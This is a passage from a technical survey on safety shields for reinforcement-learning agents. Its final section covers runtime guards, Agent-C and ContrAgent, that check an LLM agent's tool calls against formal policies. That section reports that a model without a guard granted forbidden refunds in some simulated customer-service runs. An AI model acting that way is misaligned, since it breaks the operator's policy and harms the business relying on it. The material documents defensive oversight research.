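A shield placed *before* the learner gives it a list of allowed actions at each step, and the learner chooses one. The learning algorithm has to accept such a list, and several common algorithms have versions that do. In 2017, Könighofer and colleagues proposed the same arrangement for human operators who plan drone missions, and added that the shield should explain its restrictions in simple terms.

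A shield *after* the learner checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. It can be attached to a finished policy that no longer learns, and the agent need not know that it is there. During training, however, somebody has to decide what the agent should learn from an action that never took place. Suppose the robot at A chooses "move to B" and the shield makes it wait instead. There are two options:

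- *Punish the rejected action.* The agent receives a negative reward for "move to B" and learns to avoid it without ever entering B. Unsafe choices may still remain in the final policy.
- *Give it the reward for the replacement.* The agent learns that "move to B" has the same result as waiting. It may go on choosing it forever, since the shield always corrects it.

In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

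Replacing the agent's actions can also slow learning, because the agent explores less and may link rewards to the wrong actions. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by having the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield takes the first safe one and chooses an action itself only if every action on the list is unsafe. The agent can then learn about several actions in one step.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents trained with a shield to agents given one only after training, on tasks that included a bouncing ball and a car's cruise control. The agents trained with a shield did better, and had learned policies that were nearly optimal within its limits. The others might have learned an unsafe strategy, which the shield then kept interrupting.

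### When learning still converges

Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy in any Markov decision process (MDP). Alshiekh and colleagues show that this guarantee still holds with a shield if the environment and the shield together form an MDP.

First, the agent must be able to observe the state of the shield. In the water tank, the shield sometimes forbids opening the valve because the agent closed it a second ago. An agent that sees only the water level would find that opening the valve at the same level sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. If the rule concerns only the present state and the agent's observation already determines the state of the model, as with "not in B", the agent needs no extra information.

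Second, the shield must choose replacement actions consistently. If every action the agent proposes is unsafe, the shield may pick a safe one at random, but the probabilities must not change over time. Otherwise the agent would be learning in an environment that keeps changing.

The agent then converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may be worse than the best policy without a shield. The result does not extend to algorithms that have no convergence guarantee of their own, such as many that use neural networks.

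### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents with and without shields on several small tasks. Most of the agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. The Seaquest row in the table comes from the 2017 version.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visits regions of a grid in order | do not hit walls or a moving opponent | up to 2 s | only agents without a shield had negative total rewards |
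| Car drives around a block | do not hit a wall | 2 s | with a shield, no crashes; without one, still crashing at the end of training |
| Water tank | bounds on the level and valve timing | under 1 s | both kinds of agent found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |
| Maze with a ghost, as in Pac-Man | do not touch the ghost | under 7 s | the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode |
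| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | not reported | no violations, and no change in performance |

The experiments used two grids, one of 9 × 9 cells and one of 15 × 9 with the moving opponent. On the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones found the best route. Agents that proposed a single action, or that were punished for unsafe proposals, were just as safe but learned a worse route.

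These tests gave the shields favourable conditions. In the grids, the model of the environment was exact. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the game's simulator. On a real submarine, the shield would depend on sensors for these values.

Another reason shielded agents learn faster is that the shield handles part of the task. In a newer test, described in the 2025 article, one drone had to deliver a package while avoiding another. In the shield's model, the second drone was trying to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded agent never broke the safety rule and learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the shield handled the hard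 part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

### A shield or a penalty

A common alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent breaks the rule. This needs no model of the environment, but the agent learns about the penalty only by breaking the rule.

Suppose the robot on the sloping floor earns 1 for reaching D and loses p for entering B, which ends the run. There is no penalty for taking longer. Going through C earns 0.9 − 0.1p on average, and staying at A earns 0. If p is less than 9, the best policy is to go through C, which leads to B once in ten runs. If p is greater than 9, the best policy is to stay at A, as the shield would require.

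Even with a penalty of 100, the robot can learn that C is dangerous only by sliding into B, possibly many times. It has a 59% chance of crossing C five times without sliding, and until the first slide the route looks perfect.

| | Shield | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| During training | no violations | no guarantee; the agent learns from violations |
| After training | no violations while the shield is on | no guarantee, though violations may be rare |
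| What the user must supply | a rule and a model that covers everything the environment might do | the size of the penalty |
| Robot on the slope | never enters B and never delivers | depends on p |

The shield's guarantees hold only if the model is correct. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main drawback of their method. They argue that a model is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state, because the agent could not otherwise know which actions are safe.

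A large penalty can also make the agent worse at its task. On the 9 × 9 grid, the shielded agent and the agent with an ordinary penalty both reached the highest reward, but an agent with a large penalty and no shield never did.

Combining the two methods matters most if the shield is later removed. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents in a game with two snakes. Once the shield was removed, agents that had trained with it but without feedback about unsafe actions performed worse and broke the rule more often than agents that had never had a shield, because they had never learned what it was preventing. Telling the agents which actions were unsafe reduced the violations considerably.

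*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reported a more favourable result in tasks where rewards were rare. Agents whose shield was switched off after 1,000 episodes kept outperforming agents trained without one, because the shield had helped them find the reward. Phasing the shield out gradually worked even better but did not prevent every violation.

### The cost of computing a shield

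An algorithm can solve a safety game in time proportional to the number of states plus the number of moves between them. The number of states is the product of the sizes of the automaton and the model, so it helps to leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the water tank's energy use.

The hardware shields of 2015 take longer to compute. After a mistake, they track every state that a correct output could have led to, so that they can distinguish later mistakes from correct behaviour. In the worst case, the computation time grows exponentially with the number of states in the automaton for the rules. Bloem and colleagues measured this time for an arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection. Computing a shield for one set of rules, with 12 automaton states, three inputs and three outputs, took 0.1 seconds. For another set, with 12 states, three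 inputs and seven outputs, the computation had not finished after an hour. Bloem and colleagues expect the critical rules of a real system to be few and simple.

Generating a whole controller from an arbitrary LTL formula is harder. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) describes the standard method:

1. Translate the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input. It can be exponentially larger than the formula.
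2. Make the automaton deterministic, so that each input leads to exactly one next state. This can cause a second exponential increase. The result is a parity automaton, which numbers its states and accepts a run according to the numbers that occur infinitely often.
3. Turn the automaton into a game and solve it.

The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so every method takes doubly exponential time in some cases. For n = 10, for example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

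Restricting the formula to safety properties makes the game much easier to solve, because the agent only has to avoid an error state. However, *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) notes that translating a safety formula can still produce a game with a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length. In practice, the games stay small largely because the rules are short. The automaton for the water tank rules, for example, has only six states besides the error state. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022) describes separate tracks for safety games, parity games and LTL formulas, and notes that some methods for LTL avoid building the deterministic automaton.

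A user who wants a shield to enforce a liveness property can turn the property into a safety property by adding a deadline. The time needed to compute the shield then depends on both the deadline and the rule. Bloem and colleagues computed a shield for "p happens within 256 steps" in 33 seconds. For a rule that, after a certain signal, p must happen before r does, the computation took 5.4 seconds with a deadline of 12 steps, 38 seconds with 14 steps and 377 seconds with 16 steps.

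## Shields under chance and imperfect models, 2020 to 2026

The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues built in 2018 ignore probabilities. They block an action that leads to a violation once in a million tries, just as they block one that always does. On the sloping floor, the robot may only wait at A, and this would be true even if the slope almost never caused a slide. Könighofer and colleagues point out that sensors and motors raise the same difficulty, since they rarely fail but can fail at any time. A model that leaves out these failures is too optimistic, but a shield that guards against a failure at every step may leave the policy nothing useful to do.

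### Comparing the risks of actions

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, used the probabilities instead of discarding them. For each action, a model checker computes the risk, meaning the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking that action. For the robot on the slope, the risks of entering B are:

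| Position | Action | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | wait | 0 |
| A | move to C | 0.1 |
| A | move to B | 1 |
| C | move to D or A | 0.1 |
| C | wait | 0.19 |

Waiting in C is riskier because the robot may slide now (0.1) or, if it doesn't, when it leaves (0.9 × 0.1). A shield with a bound of 0.05 blocks the move to C, so the robot never delivers the parcel. A shield with a bound of 0.2 allows the move, and a robot that goes straight on to D delivers the parcel nine times out of ten.

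Könighofer and colleagues use a fixed bound like this one, while Jansen and colleagues use a relative one. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk available in that state, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest risk. A relative bound always leaves at least one action, but it doesn't help the robot at A, because waiting there has a risk of 0 and any δ above 0 still blocks the move to C. The method suits states where every action carries some risk.

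One such situation is the arcade game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. Jansen and colleagues first learned the ghosts' typical movements in small mazes and then computed each action's risk over the next ten steps. The model for one maze had about 10¹² states, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the full game, because it left out the positions of the remaining dots, which don't affect safety. They reduced the work further by treating each ghost separately and ignoring those too far away to matter. The table shows results from 300 training games per maze.

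| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

Ten steps of lookahead are too few to prevent three or four ghosts from surrounding the player, but the shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340. In a second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, 16% of runs succeeded without a shield, compared with 71% when a shield was used at the eight crossings nearest the exit.

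Allowing some risk can also help an agent learn. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. They compared bounds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 on the risk over 20 steps. Lower bounds led to fewer crashes, but the agents with bounds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one with a bound of 0, which had to fly around a building.

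### Why small risks add up

Bounding the risk of each action can still leave a high risk over a whole run. If an agent takes a risk of 0.01 at each of 100 independent steps, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The robot can run into this problem even with a bound of 0.2. Once it is in C, waiting has a risk of 0.19, so the shield allows it. If the robot is still in C afterwards, the risk is the same, and the shield allows it to wait again. A robot that waits ten times has a 65% chance of sliding into B, although no single action exceeded the bound. This can happen because each risk is calculated as if the robot will behave as safely as possible from then on, but nothing forces it to.

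Könighofer and colleagues discuss whether a shield should count past risks. In their example, an agent chooses four times between a safe action and one with a 0.1 chance of a violation, and the total risk must not exceed 0.1. A shield that looks only at the future allows the risky action every time, because the agent could play safe afterwards, so an agent that always takes it has a 34% chance of a violation. A shield that remembers earlier choices can allow the risky action just once, but it then restricts the agent because of dangers that are already over. Könighofer and colleagues prefer to look only at the future, partly because shields with memory tend to be restrictive and hard to compute. That is reasonable for deciding what to do next, but the robot's owner can't use it to work out how often the robot will end up in B.

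### A limit on the whole run

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, require the probability of a violation, calculated at the start of the run, to be at most some number ν. They would like a shield to have two properties:

- *Safety.* Whatever policy the agent uses, the shielded policy stays within ν.
- *Permissiveness.* The shield never changes a policy that already stays within ν.

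The 2018 shields have both properties when ν is 0, but Heck and colleagues prove that some environments have no shield with both when ν is between 0 and 1.

The proof uses a small example. Chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room, the agent can take a safe action or one that certainly violates the rule, and the maximum acceptable risk, ν, is 0.5. A policy that violates the rule in only one room has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but a policy that violates it in both has a risk of 1. When the agent violates the rule in one room, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the other. The shield is therefore unsafe if it allows the bad action in both rooms, and it interferes with an acceptable policy if it blocks the action in either.

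A shield therefore needs some assumption about the branches that the agent did not take. The "optimistic" shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, weighted by the probability of reaching each decision, and allows only the safest actions once a choice would push the total over the limit. For the robot with ν = 0.2, the total develops as follows:

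1. Moving to C adds 0.1.
2. Waiting in C once adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.19.
3. Waiting again would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, for a total of 0.271, so the shield makes the robot leave.

The total is exact for a robot that follows a fixed sequence of moves, because the only other branches are slides into B. In the two-room example, the optimistic shield is unsafe because it allows the bad action in both rooms. A "pessimistic" shield, which assumes the worst about the other branches, is always safe, but it keeps the robot at A and was also far too restrictive in the experiments.

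Heck and colleagues therefore look for a safe shield that could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. There are usually several. In the example with two rooms, one allows the bad action only in the first room and another only in the second. They approach such a shield gradually:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a choice that the agent made or proposed, together with the history that led to it.
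3. Compute the risk of the worst policy that the shield would permit if it also allowed this choice.
4. If that risk is at most ν, allow the choice from now on. Otherwise, keep the shield as it is.

The choices can come from old logs or from the agent's current work. If they come from current work, the shield must stay fixed until the run ends. Otherwise, it could allow the bad action in whichever room the agent entered, and the total risk would be 1.

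The table gives results for an agent that ignored safety, with ν = 20%. Each pair of numbers gives the risk of a violation, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The middle column is for an additive version of Jansen and colleagues' shield.

| Task | Risk without a shield | Shield with no risk allowed | Limit on each action | Limit on the whole run, learned online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
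| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% |
| Drone delivery | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Larger drone delivery | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

The limit on each action failed in two of the four tasks, where it blocked nothing. It outperformed the new shield in the last task, staying within 20% while allowing more choices, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. Most of the shields that Heck and colleagues built from logs nearly reached their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. The online shield could check at least 700 choices per second. All these calculations require exact knowledge of the environment's probabilities and current state.

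### When the sensors can be wrong

A robot that mistakes position C for position A will apply the wrong rules. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that give only partial information about the true state. One kind of shield keeps a list of all the states the agent might be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), such a shield requires knowing which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states.

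These lists also treat rare sensor errors the same as common ones. If a camera can confuse any two positions, even rarely, the robot can never cross a position off its list. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) adds that earlier POMDP shields covered only safety with probability 1 over unlimited time.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the error rates. They assume that the effects of actions are known exactly and that somebody has collected sensor readings labelled with the true state. Their method works in three steps:

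1. From the labelled readings, compute a range for the probability of each observation in each state. With a confidence chosen in advance, all the true probabilities lie in their ranges.
2. While the agent runs, keep track of its belief, a probability for each state it might be in. Since the error rates are ranges, the result is a set of possible beliefs.
3. Take an ordinary shield that assumes perfect sensors. Allow an action only if, under every belief in the set, that shield would allow it with at least a chosen probability β.

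Suppose the robot is equally likely to be at A or C, and an ordinary shield allows waiting at A but not at C. The camera then reports "A", which it does with probability between 0.9 and 0.95 at A and between 0.05 and 0.1 at C. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot is at A is between 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9 and 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95. The robot may wait if β is 0.9 but not if β is 0.92.

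If the true error rates lie in their ranges, every action the shield allows meets a stated lower bound on safety over a limited number of steps. The guarantee still holds if the robot's policy changes, because the policy affects how often the robot visits C but not how often the camera misreads C. It no longer applies if fog or a dirty lens pushes the error rates outside their ranges.

Computing the exact set of beliefs is intractable, so Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a larger set with a simpler shape, which can only make the shield stricter. They tested the method on four tasks, including keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. The shield was safer than existing methods, but the version with a guarantee did not scale to the largest models. A version that samples beliefs needs less computation and did scale to those models, but it lacks the guarantee.

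### When the probabilities are unknown

Suppose the robot's owner does not know how slippery C is and simulates moving out of C ten times. There is a 35% chance that the robot never slides. In that case, a shield built directly from the data would put the risk at 0 and allow the route through C, even with a bound of 0.05.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each probability and guards against the worst value in it. At 95% confidence, a standard method gives a range of 0 to 0.31 for the slide probability after no slides in ten attempts. One slide in ten attempts gives 0.003 to 0.445, and ten in a hundred give 0.049 to 0.176. With a bound of 0.2, the robot may use C after the hundred attempts but not after only ten. A real model has many unknown probabilities, so each range has to be somewhat wider to give 95%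 confidence in all of them together.

Their shield limits the risk of the whole run by means of a violation budget. The agent starts with the total risk it may take. Whenever it acts, it also declares how much budget it will have in each possible next state, under two conditions:

- The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst probabilities in the ranges, must not exceed the current budget.
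- No state may receive less than its lowest achievable risk. A state that violates the rule must receive 1.

For simplicity, let the slide probability be exactly 0.1 and the robot's budget in C be 0.2. If the robot waits, its budget becomes 1 in B and at most 0.111 in C, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.111 is about 0.2. Leaving C requires 0.1 and waiting again requires 0.19, so the robot can wait only once, as under the optimistic shield.

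Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the budget is safe for all probabilities in the ranges, and that, under mild assumptions, the shield admits every safe policy. This does not contradict the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because here the agent has to reveal its plans for the other branches. In the example with two rooms, it must decide before it enters either room which one gets the budget for misbehaving. The policy therefore has to choose budgets as well as actions, so the shield no longer works with an arbitrary policy. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, presented an earlier version of the method that required known probabilities.

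The experiments covered two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built, while shields based on single estimates often missed it with small and moderate samples. With too little data, the ranges in one Pac-Man variant were so wide that no robust shield existed. With more samples, the rewards approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the measured rates are rough and the proof is stronger evidence.

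Sampling cannot prove that an event is impossible, so a user must know in advance which transitions can occur or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. The method also needs samples of dangerous actions, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore collect them in a simulator.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes shielding without a complete model. The agent chooses among options, which are courses of action lasting several steps, and learns to estimate the probability that an entire option will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with a shield that looked one step ahead, and task performance was equal. But a learned estimate can be wrong in ways that a confidence range would reveal.

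### When there are infinitely many states

The winning region of a safety game is easy to compute by repeated removal when the model has finitely many states, but temperatures, distances and account balances can take infinitely many values. In their 2018 water tank example, Alshiekh and colleagues divided the water level into one-litre ranges by hand. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) derives the division from the rule, which is written in LTL extended with arithmetic so that a basic condition can be a comparison between numbers.

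In their example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step, and the controller answers with a whole number y. There are two rules:

- If x is less than 10, the next y must be greater than 9.
- If x is at least 10, y must be at most x.

The rules contain only three comparisons: x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. The value of x matters only because it limits which combinations of true and false the controller can produce by choosing y. Those combinations depend on whether x is below 9, exactly 9, or at least 10, so the infinitely many values of x reduce to three cases. An ordinary LTL solver can then solve the game, and an arithmetic solver translates its answers back into numbers.

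Suppose x takes the values 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the controller outputs 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11 for y. The first four outputs obey the rules. At the fifth step, y must be greater than 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because x is now 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only number that satisfies both rules.

Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the simplified game has a solution exactly when the original does, and that the shielded controller never breaks the rules. If the first rule required y to be greater than 10, no shield would exist, because the environment could choose 9 and then 10. The guarantee is absolute, like that of the 2018 shields, and the method does not use probabilities. It can handle infinitely many possible slopes for the floor in C, but it keeps the robot at A if any of them might cause a slide.

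### Deadlines for recharging

Robots that learn in the real world have to recharge, and an agent that only avoids danger may never do so. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) enforce tasks such as recharging during training. They use signal temporal logic, which adds time windows to the operators of LTL. In their first test, an agent had to visit one of two moving chargers in every 90-step window.

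The method tracks the time to spare, which is the time left before the deadline minus the longest time the trip could take. Suppose 40 steps are left and the charger is 25 metres away. The charger can move 0.2 metres per step, so it may be 25 + 0.2 × 40 = 33 metres away by the deadline. The robot can move 1 metre per step, but wind may slow it to 0.9, so the trip takes at most 33 / 0.9, or about 37 steps, which leaves about 3 to spare. At each step, an optimisation program makes the smallest change to the learner's chosen movement that keeps this margin from falling below zero.

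The agent met the recharging rule in 99.56% of cases during training. In a harder test, it also had to visit two randomly moving targets in fixed time windows and stay with each for ten steps. It met all the requirements in 95.2% of cases. In both cases, it earned less reward than an agent without these requirements, because it had to keep leaving the area where it earned reward. Most failures were late arrivals. When the robot's top speed makes the required change impossible, the program relaxes the requirement as little as possible. Yüksel and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting delay, but the limit depends on the size of the relaxation, which nobody knows beforehand. They also assume that the robot can immediately move in any direction, which a car cannot do.

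"Recharge within every 90 steps" is a safety property of the same form as "shut the fire door within k steps", and a program can calculate the latest moment the robot can set off for a charger. "Keep recharging forever" (G F c, where c means that the robot is at a charger) has no such moment, so the method can enforce it only if the user adds a deadline.

### What a user has to supply

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that few researchers in reinforcement learning use shields because the software is hard to combine with their own. They wrote TempestPy, a Python library that computes a shield and attaches it to a standard training program. The user provides four things:

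- a model of the environment in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems, which may leave out everything that doesn't affect safety;
- a safety property, such as "reach an unsafe state within 15 steps";
- a bound on its probability, such as 0.05;
- a function that translates each of the agent's observations into a state of the model.

The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, so the user can change the bound without repeating the calculation. If every action in a state exceeds the bound, the library allows those with the lowest risk. With a bound of 0.05, a robot that ended up in C could therefore still move to A or D.

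Pranger and Könighofer tested the library on a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, where the agent had a 0.1 chance of slipping. With bounds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. These bounds apply to each action, so they don't limit the total risk of a run.

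Writing the model is still the hardest part. The library generates the model automatically for a family of grid worlds, but other users need some expertise in modelling. TempestPy also stores every state separately, which restricts it to small models. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. They add that researchers first applied shields to computer games and have only recently begun to use them in robotics and autonomous driving.

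The guarantees still depend on the model. If the model represents the floor in C as level, the shield will calculate the risk of crossing it as 0, whatever bound the user has chosen.

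## Constraints on language models that plan and call tools, 2025 to 2026

The shields for learned policies start from a formal rule and a model of the environment. A company that uses a language model as an agent often has only rules written in ordinary prose and a list of tools the model may call, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The simplest way to enforce these rules is to put them in the model's instructions and rely on the model to obey.

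### How well models obey constraints on their own

Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, tested how well language models plan under constraints. Their program, LexiCon, generates planning problems with PDDL3 constraints and describes them in English:

1. Generate an ordinary planning problem and compute a shortest plan.
2. Add a constraint that this plan violates, such as an "always" or "sometime-before" condition. Reject any constraint that makes the problem unsolvable or is redundant.
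3. Repeat the second step until the problem has the requested number of constraints.
4. Compile the constraints away with LiftedTCORE, and compute a shortest plan for the result.
5. Translate the problem into English with templates. For example, "always" becomes "must hold in every state".

In one problem, an agent has to reach a red ball, which takes four actions. LexiCon adds three constraints: a green door must stay locked, the agent must visit a certain room, and a purple box must afterwards be in another room. With these constraints, the shortest plan has 14 actions.

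The October 2025 tests used five domains with 150 problems each. OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of Blocksworld problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. The other reasoning models (GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also did worse with more constraints. Models that did not reason at length before answering, such as GPT-4.1, usually failed with more than one constraint.

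The o3 scores count a valid plan as a failure if it is even one step longer than the shortest one. Extra constraints also make the shortest plan longer, so the scores don't separate the difficulty of obeying constraints from that of making long plans. But with ten constraints, most models usually failed to find any valid plan. Some of their errors were unrelated to the constraints. In the red ball problem, o3 tried to pick up a box it was not facing, and R1 ignored the requirement about where the box should be.

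Newer models plan much better than older ones on problems without such constraints. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, accepted any valid plan, however long. In the 2026 revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems, compared with 234 for the best classical planner and 205 for GPT-5. The problems had no trajectory constraints, so these results don't show whether LexiCon's constraints would still cause trouble.

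Small models still had difficulty with safety constraints in February 2026. In *SPOC* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 24% on planning for a simulated robot when its instructions stated the constraints, and 0% when it had to infer them. GPT-5 nano scored 4% and 0%.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, trained small models to obey PDDL3 constraints. Like LexiCon, their method adds a constraint that rules out an existing plan, and it keeps the problem only if another plan works. The model then proposes plans, and a verifier scores each one:

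| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| The verifier cannot read the plan | −1 |
| An action's precondition is false | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| The plan can run but breaks a safety constraint | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| The plan is safe but misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| The plan succeeds | 1 |

Within each range, the score depends on how much closer to the goal the plan gets. If the goal starts ten steps away and a safe plan stops four steps short, it scores about −0.16, while a plan that breaks a constraint at the same distance scores about −0.46. Because the ranges don't overlap, a safe plan that makes no progress still scores higher than an unsafe one that nearly succeeds.

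After this training, models with 4 to 14 billion parameters succeeded on 70.5% to 76.0% of the test problems in October 2026. Because a verifier has the complete plan, it can catch the remaining failures before the robot moves. A customer service agent chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the previous one, so there is no complete plan to check, and a guard has to check each call just before it takes effect.

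### From a formula to a decision on a call

Take the rule that an agent must identify the user before it reads an order. Let r mean that the agent reads an order and u that it identifies the user. In temporal logic, the rule is

(¬r U u) ∨ G ¬r.

The agent either identifies the user before it reads any order, or never reads one. The first condition alone would be too strict because it would require the agent to identify every customer, even one who only asks about opening hours.

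The rule is a safety property, and a guard could enforce it with a two-state automaton. But if u only means that the agent has called the lookup tool, a failed lookup would be enough to unlock every order in the database. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, therefore include data in their rules. Their guard, Agent-C, has a rule language with operators such as Before and After. The rule for orders can be written in first-order logic, slightly simplified, as

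∀t (read(t, o) → ∃t′ < t (lookup(t′) = v ∧ owner(o) = v)).

The agent may read order o at step t only if an earlier lookup returned a user v and the order belongs to v. The table shows how the guard would decide on a series of calls if a customer named Li asked to return a camera.

| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read Li's order | Block, because there has been no lookup |
| Look up Li's email address, misspelled | Allow; the tool finds no user |
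| Read Li's order | Block, because the lookup failed |
| Look up the correct address | Allow; the tool returns Li's user ID |
| Read Li's order | Allow |
| Read another customer's order | Block, because it does not belong to Li |

At each decision, Agent-C appends the proposed call to the record of earlier calls. It then tests whether some continuation of the record would obey every rule, using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula about numbers, text and other data can be true. If no continuation would, the call would complete a bad prefix. The owner of an order may not appear in the conversation, so the tool's developer supplies a function that looks up the owner in the database. The guarantee assumes that no other program changes this data in the meantime.

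If Agent-C has access to a model's next-token probabilities, it discards only the forbidden call and has the model continue from that point. If a commercial model does not expose these probabilities, Agent-C must resubmit the whole prompt. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it adds an error message to the conversation.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 simulated customer service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The table gives percentages from December 2025. A task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy.

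| Model and setting | Compliance without Agent-C | Tasks completed without Agent-C | Tasks completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |

With Agent-C, compliance was 100% in every case. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows obeys the formal rules, so this score is expected if the rules match the policy. In 17 further shop tasks, simulated customers asked for something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the request in 29% of these runs without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C increased the average time per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

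### Contracts and unfinished duties

An agent can fail because a tool gave it bad information. Baral and colleagues had noted that ordinary temporal logic doesn't distinguish changes made by the agent from changes made by its environment. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) makes this distinction by splitting each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorizations and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. If the service fails, the failure is reported as the environment's.

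Both halves are formulas in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite trajectories. Their basic conditions are simple tests of the calls and results, such as "the refund is at most $42" or "the agent has made at most two transfers". The supervisor, ContrAgent, updates the formulas after each action by progression, as TLPlan does for plans, so the time per check does not grow with session length.

Progression can detect a violation late. Suppose a customer must eventually receive an email, but a later event forbids all further emails. The two remaining requirements contradict each other, yet neither becomes "false" on its own. Agent-C's solver could detect the contradiction immediately.

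When a call would break a contract, ContrAgent blocks it, substitutes a safe alternative, or refers it to a person. It also sends the agent a short explanation, for example that the agent must check the policy before issuing a refund.

Some contracts require a later action, such as a confirmation after every refund. Ray's theorem implies that a gate that only allows or blocks calls cannot enforce such a requirement. ContrAgent keeps track of the unmet requirement and reminds the agent of it at the end of the session. If the agent still does not send the confirmation, the supervisor records a violation, but the refund has already gone through. A stricter contract can require the confirmation as the very next action, and ContrAgent then rejects any other action.

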